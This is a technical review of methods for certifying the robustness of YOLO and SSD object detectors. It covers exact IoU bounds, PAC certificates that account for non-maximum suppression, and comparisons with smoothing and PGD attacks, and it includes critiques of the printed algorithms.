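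Brückner and colleagues find where the extremes can occur by computing partial derivatives, but there is a shorter argument. With the top and bottom edges fixed, the two lines where z₀ or z₂ equals the matching edge of the object cut the tilted rectangle into pieces. Within each piece, the intersection and the union are both linear in z₀ and z₂ as long as the boxes overlap. Their ratio therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant along any straight line in the piece, so the extremes lie at the corners of the pieces. If some permitted boxes don't overlap the object, at least one of them is at a corner of the rectangle, and the minimum is 0.

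There are at most 13 such points: the rectangle's four corners, eight points where the two cutting lines cross the lines along its sides, and the point where the cutting lines meet. The vertical edges also have at most 13 points, so checking 13 × 13 = 169 boxes is enough to find the exact minimum and maximum. The printed algorithm starts the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, so neither could ever change, and the starting values need to be swapped.

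In tests on SSD, the new method made the range between the lowest and highest IoU at least 50% narrower than the four-edge method did. However, the total running time changed by at most 5% in either direction, and the number of cases that Venus had to examine fell by at most 14%, probably because splitting narrows the ranges until the two methods give similar results. The tighter IoU bound would matter more to a verifier that analyses the network only once.

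### Choosing the box when many could be on top

An anchor-based detector outputs many boxes, and IoUCert certifies the one with the highest confidence. That box may change from one permitted image to another, so the method includes every box that could rank first. It finds the highest lower limit on confidence and keeps each box whose upper limit is at least that high. If the confidence ranges are 0.5 to 0.9, 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.6, the method keeps the first two boxes and drops the third, whose confidence is always below the second's.

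The proof succeeds if all the remaining boxes have the right class and an IoU of at least τ, and the highest confidence never falls below its threshold. If only some of these boxes pass, Venus splits the problem further.

Brückner and colleagues leave NMS to future work and assume that the detector outputs only its most confident box. Their certificate still partly applies to a detector that uses greedy NMS, because greedy NMS never suppresses the most confident box. If that box is always correct, the output always contains a correct box, for any η. However, NMS may keep false boxes elsewhere in the image, and the certificate does not exclude them.

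A failed proof is less informative about a detector with NMS. In one counterexample, a changed image lowered the IoU between a YOLOv3 network's top box and a runway from 0.89 to 0.11. By the triangle inequality for IoU, the new top box can have an IoU of at most 1 − 0.89 + 0.11 = 0.22 with the original top box, which is too low for the new box to suppress the original at any usual threshold. If the original box was still a candidate with enough confidence, and no third box suppressed it, NMS would have kept it and the detector would still have found the runway.

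### Results for SSD and YOLO

The SSD network has 11.3 million parameters and finds runways in images of 128 × 128 pixels. The YOLOv2 network is a simplified version from a verification competition, tested on VOC images with a single object. The two YOLOv3 networks are versions of YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million parameters each, trained to find runways at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels.

For each network, Brückner and colleagues chose 50 images that it handles correctly when they are unchanged. The table shows how many of these they certified, where ε is the strength of the change. The motion blur is horizontal.

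| Network | Change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | Contrast | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | Brightness | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | Contrast | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 47 | 36 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
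| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 42 | 40 | 23 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Contrast | 50 | 43 | 40 | 35 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Venus ran out of time on only three of the 2,000 cases in the table. It either certified the others or found a counterexample, so these figures almost exactly match the true robustness of the top box. Median smoothing and ObjectSeeker leave a much larger share of cases that they cannot certify and attacks cannot break.

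However, these changes are far simpler than an attacker's. A single number determines the brightness, the contrast or the amount of blur, so the permitted images lie along a line. Noise on every pixel of a 128 × 128 colour image would have 49,152 independent values. IoUCert's tests do not include such noise, so they do not show whether the method can handle it for these networks.

The scale of ε also makes it hard to compare the results with other work. The smaller YOLOv3 network passed on 28 of 50 images at a brightness change of ε = 1, which would be hard to explain if such a change could turn the whole picture white.

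The larger YOLOv3 network is more accurate than the smaller network on clean images, with a mean average precision of 98.8% at τ = 0.5 compared with 86.6%, but it is less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers cropped the images for the smaller network so that each runway was at least ten pixels in size.

The average time per image ranged from a few seconds to almost 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card. Two changes helped keep it that low. One concerns LeakyReLU, which YOLOv3 uses in place of ReLU. It multiplies negative values by a small factor α instead of setting them to zero. Earlier work enclosed this function between two lines and always gave the lower line a slope of α. Brückner and colleagues use a slope of 1 when the input can go further above zero than below it. For inputs between −2 and 5 with α = 0.1, this shrinks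 the area between the lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

The other change is to the detector's max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values. YOLOv3 and SSD normally contain these layers, but Brückner and colleagues trained versions that average the values instead, which a verifier can represent exactly. For the smaller YOLOv3 network, this barely affected accuracy. At a brightness change of 0.3, Venus certified all 50 images with average pooling, in an average of 56 seconds each. With max pooling, it certified 15 and ran out of time on 33. The proofs apply directly to the detector in use only if its designers chose layers that suit the verifier.

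### More than one object

None of the three methods has produced a proof for an image with two objects. The most confident box can fit only one of the objects well, unless they nearly coincide, and NMS may delete the box for the other.

*LipSSD*, which appeared four months after IoUCert, still describes certified defences for detectors as at an early stage, and lists IoU, NMS and box regression among the obstacles. Computing the exact minimum IoU removes the IoU obstacle for a single box.

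It could also help with the second. Suppose the limits show that a box always has the right class, a confidence of at least ι and an IoU of at least 0.81 with its object. The coarse bound on suppressors then implies that any box that deletes it at η = 0.7 has an IoU of at least 0.81 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.51 with the object. The object could then not disappear at τ = 0.5, however many other objects were in the image. At the usual η = 0.45, this argument does not protect any box, so the proof would also have to limit where the network can place a suppressor.

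## Verifying suppression over a range of network outputs

At η = 0.45, a certificate has to limit where the network can place a suppressor. Liu and colleagues do this for full-sized YOLO networks in three parts. Part 1 runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of an image and estimates a region that contains almost all of its outputs. Part 2 looks for a box that fits the object throughout the region and that no badly placed box can delete. If there is no such box, Part 2 returns an output on which the most promising box fails. Part 3 estimates whether the network could produce anything close to that output. If not, Part 3 removes that output and its surroundings from the region, and Part 2 runs again.

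Part 2 is a proof about every output in the region, but Parts 1 and 3 rely on samples, so the result is a PAC guarantee.

### Estimating the region from samples

Liu and colleagues count 25,200 predicted boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image. Each box has four coordinates, a confidence and 80 class probabilities, so the output consists of about 2.1 million numbers. Estimating a separate limit for each number would take about a billion samples under the sampling theorem they use. They avoid this by fixing the shape of the region, then estimating only its size.

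1. Run the network on 30,000 noisy copies. For each output number j, record vⱼ, its largest departure from its value on the original image.
2. Run the network on 5,000 new copies. Find the smallest factor c for which no output number in any of these copies departs by more than c · vⱼ.
3. Let the region Z contain every output in which each number j departs by at most c · vⱼ.

Suppose a box's right edge moves by at most 2 pixels in the first step and its confidence changes by at most 0.04. If the edge moves by 2.2 pixels in one of the new copies, and no other number exceeds its earlier maximum by a larger ratio, c is 1.1. The region then includes edge movements of up to 2.2 pixels and confidence changes of up to 0.044.

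The second step estimates a single number, whatever the size of the output. For Z to contain the output for at least a share 1 − α of all noisy copies, with confidence 1 − β, the theorem requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

With α = β = 0.0099, the right-hand side is 932.4 + 2 + 1,072.4 = 2,006.8, so 2,007 samples are enough.

A more direct argument needs even fewer samples. Each noisy copy has a smallest factor that would cover it, and c is the largest of these factors in the sample. Z can leave out more than a share α of all copies only if the sample contains none of the copies whose factors are in the top α. The probability of this is at most (1 − α)ᴺ, which falls below 0.0099 at N = 464. With 5,000 samples, α could be less than 0.001 at the same confidence.

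The guarantee does not depend on the 30,000 samples in the first step, but they make the region fit the outputs more closely. The fit still depends on the least stable of the 2.1 million numbers. If the confidence of one irrelevant box jumps in the second sample, c rises and all the other ranges widen.

Because Z limits the whole output at once, certificates based on the same region hold simultaneously. Before any refinement in Part 3, the detector finds all the certified objects together in at least 99% of an image's noisy copies, however many objects there are.

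### The safe set

Part 2 considers each of the network's boxes in turn. Box i is the i-th entry in the network's fixed list, and its position, class and confidence can vary within the region. It belongs to the safe set if two conditions hold for every output in Z:

- Box i has the object's class, a confidence of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the ground-truth box g.
- No other box n of that class has a confidence of at least ι, is at least as confident as box i, has an IoU of at least η with box i, and has an IoU below τ with g.

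The first condition makes box i a correct candidate, and the second excludes harmful suppressors.

If the safe set contains even one box, NMS outputs a correct box for every output in Z. To prove this, take any output in Z and any box i in the safe set. If NMS keeps box i, it is a correct detection by the first condition. If NMS deletes box i, then by the rule about suppressors it has kept another box n of the same class that is at least as confident as box i and has an IoU of at least η with it. Box n also has a confidence of at least ι, as every kept box does. The second condition rules out any box with these properties whose IoU with g is below τ, so box n is a correct detection.

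A neighbouring box can suppress box i on, say, half of the outputs without affecting the safe set, as long as the neighbour is correct on all of those outputs.

### The safe IoU threshold

Instead of checking the conditions for one value of τ, Liu and colleagues compute the highest τ that box i can support. This takes two minimisations over the region:

- τ₁(i) is the lowest IoU between box i and the object. It is 0 if box i can have the wrong class or a confidence below ι.
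- τ₂(i) is the lowest IoU with the object that any suppressor of box i can have. It is 1 if no box can delete box i.

The smaller of the two is the safe IoU threshold of box i. The object is certified if at least one box has a safe threshold above τ, and the highest safe threshold among all boxes is a lower bound on the IoU of the detection.

The computation uses Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer problems, which contain both continuous variables and variables that must be whole numbers. Each network output becomes a continuous variable with the limits from Part 1. The edges of a box are its centre plus or minus half its width or height, and the width of the intersection of two boxes is

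max(0, smaller right edge − larger left edge)

A binary variable selects which of the two terms in the maximum applies, and similar variables select the edges. The areas are products of two variables, so the constraints are quadratic.

To avoid the division in the IoU, the method rewrites it as Elboher and colleagues do, but with a trial value t in place of τ. It minimises

area of the intersection − t · area of the union

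If the minimum is at least 0, the IoU is at least t throughout the region. If it is negative, the solver also returns the output that attains it, which Part 3 can test. The method searches for t between 0 and 1, halving the interval after each answer until it is shorter than 0.00001, which takes 17 steps.

Checking one object against all candidate boxes takes 4.9 seconds on average. Most boxes are excluded before the solver runs because they cannot reach ι or cannot have the object's class.

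### How the test passes and fails

Let the object again be g = [0, 100] × [0, 100], with η = 0.45 and τ = 0.5. Boxes A and D have the same size and class as the object and differ from it only by a horizontal offset. A's offset lies between −3 and 3 pixels and its confidence between 0.80 and 0.90.

| Offset of D | Confidence of D | τ₁(A) | τ₂(A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 to 37 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.94 | 1 | Certified |
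| 33 to 37 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.46 | Not certified |
| 10 to 20 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | Certified |

In the first row, D can never outrank A, so D cannot delete A. In the second row, the confidence ranges of A and D overlap. If D has an offset of 37 and a confidence of 0.85 while A is centred on the object with a confidence of 0.80, NMS deletes A and outputs only D, whose IoU with the object is 63/137 = 0.46. In the third row, D may delete A, but D always fits the object well enough to replace A.

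A is not pruning-safe in any row, because η is below τ. The first and third rows pass only because the region limits D's position or confidence.

The test can also reject a region in which NMS never loses the object. Suppose there are two good boxes, L with an offset of −5 and R with an offset of 5, and D can have any offset between −40 and 40 and may outrank both. At an offset of 40, D deletes R and fits the object badly, so R is not in the safe set. L is excluded for the same reason at −40. But when D is too far to one side to be correct, it is also too far from the good box on the other side to delete it, so a correct box always remains, though which one depends on D's offset.

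Splitting the region would solve this. L is in the safe set on the half where D's offset is 0 or more, and R is in it on the other half. The split requires no extra network runs, because it divides only the set of outputs. Liu and colleagues do not use it.

The test also does not check whether a third box deletes the suppressor. Suppose A fits the object exactly with a confidence of 0.70, D has an offset of 37 and a confidence of 0.80, and E, a box around a neighbouring object, has an offset of 70 and a confidence of 0.90. NMS keeps E, which deletes D, and then keeps A. The object is detected, but the test counts D as a harmful suppressor and rejects A, even though every value is known exactly.

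Certificates are also lost because Z lets each output number vary independently. If noise that raises D's confidence always raises A's by the same amount, D may never outrank A in practice, but their confidence ranges can still overlap.

### A mismatch in the printed procedure

The definition of the safe set is sound, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix does not implement it. The pseudocode sorts the candidates into boxes that always have the object's class and boxes that only sometimes do. For each box in the first group, it looks for suppressors only in the second group. In the second row of the table, A and D always have the object's class, so the procedure would never compare them and would certify A with a threshold of 0.94. It also leaves the boxes in the second group with a positive τ₁, although the definition sets it to 0 when the class can be wrong.

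Another difference makes the procedure stricter than the definition. Once it finds that D could delete A somewhere in the region, it uses D's lowest IoU with the object anywhere in the region, even at positions where D is too far away to delete A. For example, if η = 0.6 and D's offset lies between 20 and 40, D can delete A only at offsets up to 28. Its IoU with the object is at least 0.56 at those offsets, so A should pass at τ = 0.5. The printed procedure uses the offset of 40 and gets 0.43, so A fails. The area bound for arbitrary suppressors already guarantees 0.55 here, without any information about D.

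The code used in the experiments may differ from the pseudocode. A reimplementation should follow the definition and compare every pair of boxes.

### Removing outputs the network cannot produce

If Part 2 fails, it returns a problematic output y from the region. The region is larger than the set of real outputs, so y may not be a real output. Part 3 estimates the distance from y to the nearest real output and removes a ball of that radius around y from Z.

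The distance from y to the nearest sampled output is not a safe radius. It can never be smaller than the true distance, and with so many output numbers it approaches the true distance very slowly. A ball of that size could cut away real outputs that no sample happened to hit. Liu and colleagues therefore shrink it:

radius = max(0, (near − K · (far − near)) / (1 + 2K))

Here *near* and *far* are the smallest and largest distances from y to 2,000 new sampled outputs. The constant K describes how real outputs are spread. It is the highest value of *near*/(*far* − *near*) among 3,000 sampled outputs, each compared with ten others.

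If y is a typical real output, its ratio *near*/(*far* − *near*) is at most K, so the numerator is zero or negative and nothing is removed. If y lies at a distance t from a typical real output, *near* can be at most t larger and *far* at most t smaller than at that output. The numerator is then at most (1 + 2K)t, so the radius is at most t and the ball does not reach that output. For example, with K = 4, *near* = 30 and *far* = 32, the radius is (30 − 8)/9 ≈ 2.4, a small fraction of the distance to the nearest sample.

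The paper allows a ball to cover only some of the output numbers. The method needs this to work, because with a ball in all 2.1 million dimensions, the solver could easily move the output outside the ball by changing the values of unrelated boxes while keeping the two troublesome boxes exactly where they are.

The algorithm returns "unsafe" if the radius is 0.01 or less, or if it reaches the limit on refinements. This verdict means that the method could not certify the object. It does not prove that the object can disappear, because the radius is a deliberately low estimate and Part 2 can reject a region that contains no failure.

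### The guarantee for the whole run

Each round of refinement may remove up to a fraction α of the real outputs and adds another risk that the sample is misleading. After T rounds, the object is detected in more than 1 − (1 + T)α of the noisy copies. All the experiments use T = 1 and α = β = 0.0099, so the object is detected in more than 98% of the noisy copies, with 98% confidence. Part 3 reuses the samples from Part 1 to find K, so the total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples.

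Liu and colleagues compare this with 11.6 million samples for a standard method they call RCPN and more than 100 million for another method, DeepPAC. The RCPN figure assumes that the method estimates 25,200 unknowns, one per predicted box. But whether a given object is detected in a noisy copy is a single yes-or-no question, which a much simpler test answers.

A sampling test runs the complete detector, including NMS, on n random noisy copies of the image and checks whether it finds the object in each one. If the true failure rate were above 2%, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 2% at n = 194. So 194 successes in a row give the same guarantee of 98% probability at 98% confidence, without any analysis of NMS. With 37,000 successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to about 0.011% at the same confidence.

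The three-part method examines combinations of boxes that no sample contained, so it may exclude more failures than its theorem states. But its formal guarantee is weaker than the one the same number of plain tests would give for an object that passes them all. Part 2 would be far more useful if it used a region certain to contain every output.

### Results on COCO

The experiments cover medium and large versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, and two versions of YOLOv3. They use 100 COCO images with 527 objects, uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255 on every value, η = 0.45 and ι = 0.25. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues ran each network on a million other noisy copies and labelled each object robust or not. The table gives the share of objects in each group that received a certificate at τ = 0.5. The times are averages, presumably per object, on a server with eight graphics cards.

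| Network | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Not robust, ε = 1/255 | Not robust, ε = 2/255 | Time at ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 109 s |
| YOLOv3-SPP | 95.6% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 109 s |
| YOLOv5, medium | 96.0% | 92.4% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 44 s |
| YOLOv5, large | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 132 s |
| YOLOv8, medium | 97.3% | 93.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 51 s |
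| YOLOv8, large | 95.1% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 132 s |
| YOLO11, medium | 95.0% | 93.1% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 59 s |
| YOLO11, large | 94.9% | 85.2% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 147 s |

RCPN with a million samples took between 7 and 10 minutes. No earlier verifier of an unmodified detector had handled networks of this size.

For the large YOLO11 at a noise level of 1/255, 390 of the 527 objects were robust and 137 were not. Most of the 137 are probably objects that the network misses even without noise, since noise this faint rarely causes a miss. Based on the percentages, 370 of the robust objects and four of the others received a certificate, or 71% of all objects.

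Across all 16 combinations of network and noise level, about 32 of roughly 5,500 certificates went to objects that the test had labelled not robust. These cases are consistent with the theorem, which allows failures in up to 2% of noisy copies, because a test with a million copies can detect much rarer failures. An object that passes on all million copies has a failure rate below 0.0004% at 98% confidence, which is a much stronger guarantee than the certificate gives.

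On 40 images from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles, every object with a certificate passed the test, but the noise was only a third as strong. It changed each pixel value by at most a third of a brightness level, which rounding the image back to whole levels would erase.

### What happens under attack

Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that they target realistic disturbances such as sensor noise rather than adversarial attacks. Still, they compare their IoU bounds with the results of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image step by step in the direction that most reduces the fit of the best box. For the large YOLO11 at ε = 1/255 and τ = 0.5, the average gap between the bound and the IoU under attack was 0.49 for their method and 0.54 for RCPN. They interpret the smaller gap as a tighter bound.

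A bound against attacks would have to lie below the IoU under attack. The paper does not state whether its bounds do, but the averages show that they cannot all lie below it. If they did, the IoU under attack would average at least 0.49. The RCPN bound is essentially the lowest IoU in a million random copies, and random noise does less damage than an attack, so this bound should lie above the IoU under attack. Its average would then be at least 0.49 + 0.54 = 1.03, but an IoU cannot exceed 1.

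The attack therefore probably gives the lowest value, the certified bound a higher one and RCPN the highest. At τ = 0.7, the gap between the bounds and the IoU under attack is 0.45 for the same network. Since no bound exceeds 1, the IoU under attack would average at most 0.55 if the bounds lie above it, which is well below 0.7. PGD very probably hides many objects that the method labels safe, though the paper does not report how many.

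The earlier comparison of random noise and directed changes would suggest this result. It also means that closeness to PGD is a poor measure of a PAC bound's quality. The bound should be close to the IoU that 98% of the noisy copies meet or exceed. A bound further below that value is closer to PGD only because it is more pessimistic.

Another appendix varies η and ι and reports gaps of 0.07 to 0.16 for the method, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 in the main experiments. The difference is hard to explain because the appendix does not identify the network or images used.

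### Certifying against false boxes

The same region can be used to certify other properties, because only the conditions in Part 2 change. To exclude false boxes, Liu and colleagues require every box that could reach ι to keep an IoU of at least τ with some real object throughout the region. NMS only removes boxes, so if every candidate meets this requirement, every output box does too.

Leaving out suppression simplifies the proof but makes its condition strict, because a badly placed duplicate box prevents a certificate even if NMS always deletes it. The condition also ignores labels, so a "dog" box on a car does not count as a false detection.

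The test used only ten COCO images and the large YOLO11 model. The method certified 92.3% of robust cases under uniform and Gaussian noise and 85.7% under salt-and-pepper noise, with no false certificates. These percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as 12 out of 13 and 12 out of 14. Salt-and-pepper noise normally turns scattered pixels black or white, as a transmission fault might. Here it changed 5% of the values by a single brightness level, so the result is weak evidence about real transmission faults.

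The appendix also describes a check for wrong labels, but reports no results for it. The check requires every output box to have an IoU below τ with every object of another class. A correct box around a rider could fail this check if the rider and the bicycle overlap enough.

### Comparison with median smoothing

Liu and colleagues compared their method with median smoothing on 50 COCO images with Gaussian noise. For noise with a standard deviation of two thirds of a brightness level and τ = 0.5, the average gap to PGD was 0.54 for their method and 0.59 for smoothing. All the objects certified by their method passed the test with random noise, compared with 96% of those certified by smoothing. With half as much noise, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.44, and 99% of certified objects passed for both methods.

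These figures don't show which method is better, because smoothing covers a smoothed detector under worst-case changes, while the PAC certificate covers the original detector under random noise.

The noise level also puts smoothing at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, about a hundred times the higher noise level used here. Liu and colleagues calculate that smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a Euclidean budget of 2/255 with a standard deviation of a third of a brightness level. There ε/σ is 6, so the certificate depends on percentiles that only one noisy copy in a billion reaches. At Chiang and colleagues' noise level, ε/σ is 0.03 for the same budget, and the required percentiles lie close to the median.

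### Towards a deterministic proof

Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound, even for small models, without explaining why. They are right in the deterministic sense, since a PAC certificate allows exceptions by design. This does not undermine the claim of 98% probability, provided the software follows the definition of the safe set.

Part 2 verifies NMS deterministically, but only for a given region of outputs. A deterministic certificate for the whole detector would also need a region that provably contains every output, such as the ranges that CROWN computes. Memory is the obstacle to computing such bounds for full-sized YOLO networks. For small networks, Liu and colleagues describe a deterministic version of Part 3, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on the distance from y to any real output. They tested it on a six-layer runway detector and obtained higher IoU bounds,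 but that network predicts a single box and so does not need NMS.

No published proof in this literature combines the two steps for a detector with NMS. *VerifIoU* and Brückner and colleagues both leave this to future work. Brückner and colleagues argue that considering only the most confident box loses no generality for images with one object, because every filter keeps that box. But their definition of a correct result requires exactly one output box, and a proof about the top box alone cannot guarantee that only one box remains after NMS.

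Their verifier already computes ranges for the position, class and confidence of every box in SSD and YOLOv3-tiny, which is all the safe-set test needs. Combining the verifier with the test could produce the first deterministic certificates for images with several objects. It is not yet known whether the ranges would be narrow enough, because the test has to rule out harmful suppressors among all the candidate boxes, while the existing proofs only have to cover the boxes that could rank first.
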